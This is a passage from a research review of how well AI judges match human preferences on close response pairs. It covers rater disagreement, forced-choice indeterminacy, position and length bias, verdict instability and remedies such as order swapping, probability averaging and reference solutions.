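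In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, four people and a judge scored the same 168 images, and the judge agreed with the group more closely than any one person did. The judge's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. Comparing the judge with an average of four people instead of three probably accounts for only about 0.02 of its lead. However, the researchers chose images from across the full range of the judge's own scores. This gives very high and very low scores more weight than a random sample would, and it may have raised the judge's correlation with people.

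Mukherjee and colleagues also report pairwise preferences from a second dataset, of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. It combines the labels of 15 annotators without recording who gave which one, so nobody can calculate how often two of them agreed on the same pair. Across 2,430 pairs, with ties as a third verdict, the AI judges' average kappa was 0.445 with each other and only 0.128 with humans. Agreement between judges cannot replace the missing human baseline. On linguistic acceptability, two judges correlated with each other at 0.356, almost exactly the human-human level, but with people at only 0.207.

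## Why do humans split on a pair?

An even vote can mean that the two responses are about equally good, that raters want different things, or that some raters missed an error. The votes look the same in all three cases, but an AI judge should give a different verdict in each.

The two lists of Japanese business etiquette in the MT-Bench study are about equally good, so a judge should call them a tie. If it has to pick a winner, either choice is reasonable, and we can't learn anything about its ability from a mismatch with a human vote.

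*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of raters wanting different things. Seven people compared two answers to a question about which design of stand mixer to buy. One answer recommends the bowl-lift design in two sentences because it is sturdier. The other recommends the tilting head, complains about getting buttercream on your wrist, and compares the bowl-lift mixer to some jobs and relationships. Three people preferred each answer and one abstained. Calling this pair a tie would hide a large difference between the answers. A judge would be more useful if it predicted that people would split, or applied a standard that the developer has chosen, such as a preference for short answers.

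Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error that raters could easily miss. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain group in modular arithmetic. One response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A rater who doesn't know number theory might well find that convincing. If the other response is correct, a judge should prefer it regardless of how people voted.

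### What divides raters in preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They used the full HelpSteer2 set because the public release leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

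A pair counts as having diverging preferences if raters favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. The table shows how often each cause appeared. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

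| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
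| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

One prompt open to several readings was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other imitated the software's command line. Each does what the user asked, under a different reading. On a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the responses differed in length, at 356 and 53 words.

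Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not rater error. The categories make this plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. They inferred the causes by reading the responses and did not ask the raters why they voted that way. They also did not report how often the same features appear in pairs where raters agreed. If, say, 40% of those pairs also differ noticeably in length, length may not explain the disagreements.

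The definition of a diverging pair also favours their conclusion. It excludes every split in which all the preferences were slight, where we would expect to find most pairs of nearly equal quality. The results therefore apply only to splits in which at least one person felt strongly.

The high rate of divergence doesn't rule out noise either. Suppose one response in every pair is better and each of four raters independently picks it 88% of the time. The raters still wouldn't all agree on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴), even though none of them has unusual tastes.

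### How AI judges handle diverging preferences

On MultiPref, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested was as decisive when human preferences diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when they diverged, naming a winner on 57.3% of those pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. But where raters significantly preferred opposite responses, it named a winner 65.0% of the time, as often as when they agreed. It also named a winner on 51.9% of the pairs that most raters had scored as ties.

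Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal evaluator would declare a tie on diverging pairs. This would stop a judge from rewarding one side of a disagreement, but it would also give the stand-mixer answers and the etiquette lists the same verdict. A developer who saw only ties could not tell whether the choice between two versions of a product made no difference to users or divided them.

When a judge names a winner on such pairs, it may be choosing between policies on which developers disagree. Some developers want their models to refuse a request if anyone might consider an answer unsafe, and others want them to help. On diverging pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to responses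 that asked what the user meant. A model deliberately trained to refuse or to ask for clarification would lose comparisons for doing so.

The researchers also tested whether reward models can tell diverging pairs from agreed ones. For standard reward models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured success as the probability that a random diverging pair is rated more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Standard reward models achieved only 0.40 to 0.49. Models trained to predict the spread of human opinion as well as the average achieved 0.58 to 0.65. A small score difference is therefore a poor indicator of whether people disagree, and even a model built to detect disagreement often misses it.

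### Seeing the same differences and weighing them differently

Cao and colleagues separate perception (how a rater compares two responses on one attribute) from prioritisation (how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice). Two people might agree that one answer is shorter and the other more detailed, but disagree about whether brevity or detail matters more.

The researchers tested this on 23 response pairs: 21 that AI judges had disagreed about and two controls. Seven people chose the better response in each pair and answered two or three questions about single attributes, such as which response was more concise or more humorous. The researchers then compared every two raters who had both given a definite answer.

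| Pairs judged | Agreement on the better response | Agreement on single attributes |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 246 of 396 (62.1%) | 1,003 of 1,087 (92.3%) |
| 21 that divided AI judges | 204 of 354 (57.6%) | 942 of 1,015 (92.8%) |
| 2 controls | 42 of 42 (100%) | 61 of 72 (84.7%) |

Even raters who preferred opposite responses agreed on 89.9% of the attribute comparisons. On 12 of the 23 pairs, no two raters gave conflicting answers to any attribute question, yet the raters disagreed about the winner. In one of these pairs, two drafts of a business email, everyone found the first draft warmer and the second more direct, and the overall vote was 3 to 4.

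These results fit the idea that people saw the same differences and weighed them differently. But the researchers chose pairs whose differences were easy to see, and selected two or three attributes for each from a list of 87. People agree more easily on which of two emails is more direct than on which is better, so a large part of the 30-point gap could come from the choice of questions. The questions also omitted differences that may have mattered. For example, the two stand-mixer answers recommend different mixers, and some people may have voted for the answer that recommended the one they would buy.

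Only one of the 55 attribute questions asked which final answer was more correct. It was about a control pair of responses to a puzzle that asks for a way to make 1,000 using eight 8s and only addition. One response gave a valid sum, and the other used multiplication and subtraction. All seven people preferred the valid sum, but the error was plain, so the study hardly tests how people vote when an error is easy to miss.

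Another pair shows how that might happen. Both responses explain what a kilowatt-hour is. The longer one correctly defines it as an amount of energy, then adds that it means "the rate at which energy is used", which is wrong because kilowatts measure the rate. Six of the seven people preferred this response. Nobody asked them about accuracy, so some may have noticed the mistake and decided that its helpful example outweighed it. When Cao and colleagues asked 21 AI judges which response was more accurate, only six consistently chose the shorter one.

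AI judges also disagree more about correctness than about many other attributes. When two judges preferred opposite responses, they agreed on which final answer was more correct 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. So judges may perceive correctness differently before they weigh it against other attributes.

The researchers' evidence that AI judges with opposite preferences otherwise assess responses similarly is weaker than it looks. Across 50,013 response pairs, these judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but that figure covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons where each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders. With a single reading in one order, agreement was 69.5%. Such exclusions affect the human figures much less, since those cover 94% of the possible attribute comparisons.

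There is better evidence that judges differ in their priorities. For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight to each attribute to predict the judge's overall choices. A judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted on different halves of the data (reliability of at least 0.91), but different judges' weights correlated at 0.61 on average. When the researchers kept the judges' attribute readings and refitted the weights to each dataset's reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of the original mismatch was therefore a difference in priorities, which a developer could correct without improving how the judge reads the attributes.

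Those reference labels also conflict across datasets. Longer responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. A judge with a fixed preference for detail would therefore score higher on Nectar, even if it assessed the responses equally well in both.

### Do people repeat their own votes?

Some disagreement between people may be inconsistency that would appear even if one person judged the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared the same responses again after three days.

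| Original preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People repeated a slight preference only a little more often than if they had tossed a coin. The failures to repeat include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. With only 29 slight preferences, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Still, people did not repeat more than a quarter of their strong preferences three days later, so it is hard to treat every vote as a settled taste.

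Repeat votes can separate inconsistency from taste. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person votes for the first response on a given pair, and let $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ measure how much that probability varies between people. Let $R$ be the rate at which people agree with themselves on a second vote, and $H$ the rate at which two different people agree. If votes are independent and nobody calls a tie, then

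$$R - H = 2\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

If everyone is equally unsure about a pair, raters agree with their own repeat votes as often as they agree with each other. If 60% of people always prefer the first response and the rest always prefer the second, self-agreement is 48 points higher than agreement between raters (100% versus 52%). A dataset with repeat votes and several raters per pair could show where real pairs fall between these extremes.

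Having the same rater vote again would not reveal errors the rater missed. A rater who doesn't know what the Sieve of Eratosthenes does will probably miss an error about it both times, and the matching votes will look like a firm preference. Someone has to check the facts to find these cases.

Asking many people how strongly they prefer one response over another could help distinguish near-equal pairs, where most preferences are weak, from divisive pairs, where most are strong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 response pairs, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts, and recorded whether each preference was strong or weak. It tests AI judges and reward models on responses of similar human-rated quality and, separately, on responses with high human disagreement.

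### What a forced choice hides

A single rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when raters lack context or when the instructions don't fully define the quality in question. For example, if the instructions don't specify whether sarcasm counts as toxic, a rater might find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a sarcastic comment.

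Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. To apply this to a pair of responses, let $s_1$ be the share of people who would accept only the first response as the winner, and $s_{12}$ the share who would accept either. If people in the second group pick the first response with probability $f$ when they have to choose, the vote share is

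$$p = s_1 + f\,s_{12}$$

An even vote could come from two opposed camps of equal size, with $s_1 = 0.5$ and $s_{12} = 0$. It could also come from people who would all accept either response and pick at random, with $s_1 = 0$, $s_{12} = 1$ and $f = 0.5$. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two populations.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers a rater finds reasonable only if the task has a separate option for every possible set of reasonable answers. A choice between two responses therefore needs a third option that raters are told to use whenever either response could reasonably win. Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators no third option, and the MT-Bench researchers discouraged labellers from using theirs, so some people who would have accepted either response probably picked a winner anyway.

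Forcing a choice between responses can affect which AI judge looks best. A judge and a person may find the same options acceptable but pick different ones, which lowers the judge's agreement score. Another judge might score higher by resolving ambiguous cases as people do, even if it differs from them about which options are acceptable.

To measure the effect, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 tasks that involved rating single items for qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They prompted each model ten times per item in each format. The human data contained only forced choices, so they modelled the missing response sets by varying the probability that a person who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They kept this probability within the range they had measured for the models. They then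 checked how well each agreement measure identified the judge that would perform best at filtering content or estimating how common a quality is.

On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced choices. When the researchers compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. Rankings did not change this much on every task. On one natural language inference task, the same model came first on both an ordinary agreement measure and a test of how accurately it estimated prevalence.

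The 30% figure depends on how the researchers modelled human response sets. They assumed that within a task, everyone who chose the negative option was equally likely to have accepted the positive one, whatever the item. But people probably find both ratings acceptable more often for sarcasm than for an obvious insult. The experiment shows that forced choices can lead to badly wrong rankings of judges under plausible assumptions, but not how often this happens with real raters. The tasks also involved single items, so the size of the effect on pairwise preferences is unknown.

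Comparing the full distribution of forced choices, rather than only the most common choice, helps when few people would accept both options. But it doesn't recover the information that forced choices leave out, so the distribution-based measure that Elangovan and colleagues proposed is also vulnerable. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

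### Is the majority the right target?

Developers usually combine several human votes into a majority label and treat dissent as noise. This makes sense if raters broadly share a view of which response is better and sometimes make mistakes, because adding votes then makes the label more reliable.

If people disagree because their tastes differ, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the minority's size. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets should preserve this variation. It recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of the people a model will serve, and publishing each rater's labels so that developers can model the spread of preferences. It concedes that real variation is still hard to tell from annotation error in practice.

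Suppose 60% of votes favour the longer response on every pair in a dataset, and a judge always picks the longer one. Its accuracy against the majority of a very large panel is 100%, whatever the reason for the other 40% of votes. If those votes are slips, the judge has picked the response that everyone would prefer on reflection. If they come from people who always want shorter answers, the judge is wrong for those people every time, and a developer who relies on it will keep choosing models that those people like less.

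Following the majority can still be reasonable when tastes differ, because a chatbot that knows nothing about a user has to give some default answer, and the more popular one will please more people. But in that case, agreement with the majority measures popularity among a particular group of raters, and calling it accuracy implies that the minority was wrong. The majority can also be wrong about facts, as the votes on the kilowatt-hour responses may show.

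Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on pairs where people largely agree. This would avoid penalising a model for a legitimate choice of style or policy. But it would also remove pairs that divided people because one response contained an error, and many of those pairs still have a correct verdict.

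## What errors do AI judges make on close pairs, and what reduces them?

A small, constant bias barely affects an AI judge's verdicts on clear pairs, but it can decide close ones. Suppose a judge sees response A first and picks it with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k g + b)}}$$

Here $g$ is how much better A is than B, $k$ is how strongly the judge reacts to that gap, and $b$ is its bias towards whichever response comes first. When A comes second, the bias works against it and $+b$ becomes $-b$. With no bias and $k = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry curve. *LLMAdBench* fits a version that also allows ties. With $k = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the formula gives these results:

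| Quality gap | Picks A when A comes first | Picks A when A comes second | Average | The two orders give different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 4% |
| 1 | 92% | 82% | 87% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 43% | 55% | 53% |

At a quality gap of 2, the order of the responses changes the judge's chance of picking the better one by 2 percentage points. At a gap of 0.1, it changes that chance by 24 points. At any gap below $b/k$, which is 0.25 here, the judge usually picks the worse response if it comes first.

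Even an unbiased judge can produce order flips, which are verdicts that change when the responses swap places. Without bias, this judge would pick A 55% of the time in either order at a gap of 0.1, and its two verdicts would still differ about half the time. A high flip rate mainly shows that the judge is close to guessing. The direction of the flips reveals bias. In this model, the ratio of flips that favour the first position to flips that favour the second is $e^{2b}$, whatever the quality gap. The ratio is 2.7 for $b = 0.5$ and 1 for an unbiased judge.

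### Verdicts that change with the order

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs with almost no quality gap. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, then showed the two answers to three judges in both orders. In a few cases, the judge's output was in the wrong format.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
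|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4's flips favoured the first answer 24 times and the second 4 times, which implies a $b$ of about 0.9 if we ignore ties. A judge with that bias would pick the first of two equally good answers 71% of the time. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 flips, but an unbiased judge would very rarely produce such an uneven split. The 65% may include questions on which GPT-4 called a tie in both orders, so the share on which it had a stable preference could be lower.

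Part of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A", which the standard prompt gives to the first answer's author. When the researchers changed the names, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 56.2% of cases. When its verdict changed with the order, it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues warn that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate; a judge that called every pair a tie, for example, would be perfectly consistent.

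*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how order flips vary with the quality gap. Its test set, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. A separate reward model gave the hard answers more similar scores, and people took 10.4 minutes to compare two of them, against 7.3 minutes for the easy ones. The table shows how often verdicts changed with the order of the answers, including changes to or from a tie.

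| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Two different people | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The rate roughly triples for most judges. One judge's rate on the hard version was 38.8% with answers from Gemini and 38.6% with answers from a Qwen model, so the source of the answers seems to matter little. The rates combine position bias with ordinary randomness, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from bias.

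The human figures are not a fair benchmark for the AI judges. Feng and colleagues showed the two response orders to different people, so the 33.2% includes disagreement between raters, while each AI judge was compared only with itself.

When a judge sees the same pair in both orders and gives conflicting verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong. GPT-5-Chat gave conflicting verdicts on 43.6% of the hard pairs, so at least 21.8% of its verdicts on those pairs were wrong. The minimum for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12.5%. The true error rates could be much higher, because a judge can also make the same mistake in both orders.

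The researchers also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question's six answers would have to change to fit a single ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes on the hard version. At least 3.75 of those were needed because its verdict flipped on 25% of the 15 pairs when the answers swapped order, so few of its contradictions were cycles in which it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A.

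When two responses are nearly identical, newer judges still sometimes change their verdict if the order of the responses is swapped. The pairs in *LLMAdBench* differ only in where an advertisement appears in the same answer. Eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average. The most stable judge did so 24.4% of the time.

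The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of the responses. This stops one model's responses from always getting the better position, which matters when researchers average many verdicts, but it doesn't correct any individual verdict.

A second remedy is to ask the judge for a verdict with the responses in each order and call a tie when the two verdicts conflict, as the MT-Bench study did. In the model above, this turns 53% of pairs with a gap of 0.1 into ties, but only 4% of those with a gap of 2. On the close pairs that the judge still decides, it is right 60% of the time, up from 55%. But it names the better response on only 28% of all close pairs and the worse one on 19%. The rule withholds uncertain verdicts but doesn't make the judge better at telling the responses apart.

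Withholding verdicts can still make a judge look much better. If half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.1, the judge is right on 76% of them when the responses are shown in random order. Excluding pairs with conflicting verdicts raises this to 87%, but only a third of the remaining pairs are close.

Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders can recover verdicts that the tie rule discards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict when it picks a winner. At a gap of 0.1, the judge in the model gives A 67% in one order and 43% in the other. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 55%, which favours A. If the bias is equally strong in both orders, it cancels out and the average always favours the better response.

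Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two approaches in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, giving half credit for a tie. Merging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. Replacing a tie with a correct verdict adds only half credit, so for accuracy to rise 16.4 points on RewardBench, the tie rule must have left at least about a third of the pairs undecided. Merging is possible only when the developer has access to the judge's probabilities.

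The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge. In a similar comparison, merging raised its accuracy by less than one point on RewardBench and by at most one point on MT-Bench. The researchers used only the MT-Bench pairs on which all human raters agreed. These results show that merging helps when the judge has no clear preference between two responses, but they don't show whether it helps on pairs that people find close.

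### Verdicts that change from run to run

Judges also change their verdicts when they see the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges on 29 questions, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every response out of 10, also 50 times.

On average, about 14% of each judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same question. Most of this instability came from 15 of the 29 questions, where an average of 23.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of runs.

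The order of the responses may have contributed to these changes. The paper says the order was randomised but also describes response A as the one shown first, so it isn't clear how much the order varied. GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written response A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could produce the same result.

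The judges named winners even though their own scores barely differed. The average gap between a pair's mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences.

But some of those small gaps probably reflect a real preference. A judge's scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores should vary by only about 0.12 points. GPT-4.1-mini's average gap is three times that. Both sets of responses also averaged above 9, leaving little room for a difference to show. As Landesberg found with Chatbot Arena responses, asking a judge to compare two responses directly can reveal differences that don't appear when it scores them separately.

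Scoring two responses separately and comparing them directly give different results more often on close pairs. In SAGE, GPT-5-Chat's two methods gave the same result on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 68.5% and 32.5%. Tied scores may account for many of the mismatches, so these rates don't show which method is more accurate.

Setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero makes its verdicts more consistent. The share of verdicts that differed from the most common one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But this only makes the judge give its most likely verdict more often, so if position bias makes the worse response its most likely choice, it will pick that response almost every time.

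Another way to reduce errors is to repeat the comparison and take a majority vote. A single run in Yagubyan's study matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Raising that to 95% on average took 11 runs. For the 15 unstable questions, 15 runs reached 90%, but even 50 did not reach 95%.

Those percentages measure how well a few runs predict the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. At a gap of 0.1, the judge in the opening table picks the better response 43% of the time when that response comes second. Repeating the comparison in that order makes a wrong verdict more likely. A majority of 11 runs picks the better response only 31% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 7%. Running half the comparisons in each order fixes this, because the bias then favours each response equally often.

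Averaging numerical scores works in the same way. Suppose a judge's score for a response is its true quality $q$ plus a constant bias $\beta$ and a random error $\varepsilon_i$ that differs in each run. The average of $n$ scores is

$$\bar{s} = q + \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

If the errors are independent, the spread of the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ runs, so three runs cut it by 42%. More runs do not change the bias.

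In *ReFigBench*, averaging three runs raised GPT-5.4's agreement with humans most for the smallest score differences, but only to about chance.

| Difference between the judge's two scores | Votes, one run | Agreement, one run | Votes, average of three | Agreement, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to less than 5 points | 610 | 58.2% | 624 | 60.7% |
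| 5 to less than 10 points | 816 | 70.2% | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 1,090 | 90.9% |

The groups contain different pairs before and after averaging, because a pair moves to another group when its score difference changes. The overall rate is a better guide, and it rises from 72.4% to about 75%.

Even the rise from 46.7% to 53.2% may come mostly from how ties were counted. The three-run figures exclude 39 votes on slides with equal average scores, while the single-run figures seem to include ties. If the researchers counted ties as misses in the single run, doing the same after averaging would give a rate of about 48%.

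Some of GPT-5.4's disagreements with the annotators appeared in every run. For two of the models, the annotators preferred the slides from the more specialised method, but GPT-5.4 gave higher average scores in all three runs to the other method, whose slides were easier to edit. Averaging more runs wouldn't change the weight that the scoring instructions give to editability.

A developer can also get more information from a single run by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and another response an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

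A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score or verdict. Using the average of that distribution instead of the most likely value improved accuracy in 92 of the 120 comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran, and it requires no extra runs. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's tied on 35%. The response with the higher average score was the correct winner in about 70% of those ties.

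Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before judging can remove much of this information. When GPT-4o did this, its probabilities for the winner of a RewardBench comparison were almost always close to 0 or 1. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses separately, its average score was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But explanations helped the smaller judges when they compared two responses directly.

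Feng and colleagues found that more reasoning slightly improved the consistency of another model, gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't contradict the results for Llama, because reasoning can make a judge give the same verdict more often without making that verdict more accurate.

### Biases that follow a response

Judging each pair in both orders cancels out position bias but not a preference for long responses, because the same response is longer in both orders. Zheng and colleagues tested this preference with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list above the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

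These pairs differ so little in content that even a mild preference for length would determine the judge's choice. The problem also occurs outside artificial examples. In Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, when people preferred the shorter response, GPT-4o agreed with them only slightly more often than chance.

A judge may also favour responses that sound as if a stronger model wrote them. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models solve mathematics problems, then had a judge decide whether both answers were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. They averaged the results over both answer orders, so position bias can't explain them.

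When one model solved a problem and the other got it wrong, the judges' accuracy rose steeply with the correct model's lead over the other on the whole dataset. That lead explained more than 78% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker one was right.

Each of these pairs has one right and one wrong answer, so the quality gap, measured by correctness, is always the same. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and that the judges respond partly to style. In support, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' decisions from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, and these were right about 70% to 75% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from predicting a judge's most common verdict, and some from wording that reflects how hard the problem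 is.

The choice of problems may also explain the low accuracy. When a strong model fails on a problem that a weak one solves, the problem may contain something that misleads strong models in particular. The judges were also capable language models, so it may have misled them too. A judge with accuracy below 20% didn't necessarily choose the wrong answer in the other cases, because it could have called both answers right or both wrong.

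An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having one model rewrite both solutions in the same style. If judges rely on style, they should then be more accurate when the weaker model is right. If they share the stronger model's misunderstanding, rewriting should make little difference.

Judges can also detect errors when one model wrote both answers, as Claude 3.5 did on most of Frick and colleagues' mathematics pairs. A preference for the stronger model is therefore at most one of several influences on their verdicts. It may even improve a judge's average accuracy, since the stronger model is usually right, but it makes the judge less accurate on pairs where the stronger model is wrong.

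Giving the judge a reference solution addresses the error more directly than repeating the judgment or swapping the order of the responses, because it provides evidence that the two responses may lack. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 10 mathematics questions in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it was asked to reason step by step and to 3 when it was given a reference solution. The test was small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

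When answers are easy to compare, the judge's own solution may be more useful than its verdict. Stephan and colleagues had each judge solve the problems itself, then took the majority answer among the judge and the two original models. On average, this did at least as well as having the judge choose between the two models' answers.

Open-ended questions may have no reference solution. Feng and colleagues instead had a judge write a list of criteria for each question and use that list for every pair of answers to it. This reduced order flips by 16.1%, which suggests that the judge had been applying different standards to different pairs. But fixed criteria can preserve a bias, as the points for editability did in *ReFigBench*, so developers still need to check the criteria against what people want.

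### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges reduces errors only if its members make different ones. Feng and colleagues used SAGE to compare two three-model panels with the best single judge in each.

| Panel | Easy pairs, best judge | Easy pairs, panel | Hard pairs, best judge | Hard pairs, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Weaker models | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

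Panel voting reduced the order-flip rate by 7% and 13% on the easy pairs, but by only 2% and 4% on the hard pairs, where the judges were least reliable.

Having copies of one judge debate before reaching a verdict often made the results worse. A small Qwen model's order-flip rate on the hard pairs rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. Changing the number of rounds, the judges' assigned roles or the way they exchanged arguments didn't bring the order-flip rate below its level without debate.

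*LLMAdBench* tests a panel of AI judges against human preferences. Its pairs come from 258 conversations in which the same advertisement appears before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared the versions on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of these human preferences, then tested it alongside the eight untrained judges on conversations it hadn't seen. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict, with ties as a third option.

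| Judge | Advertisement labelled as sponsored | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight untrained judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

A majority vote of the eight untrained judges was still significantly less accurate than the trained model, with or without the label. The eight were among the most capable models available, and each was probably far better than Qwen3-8B at most tasks.

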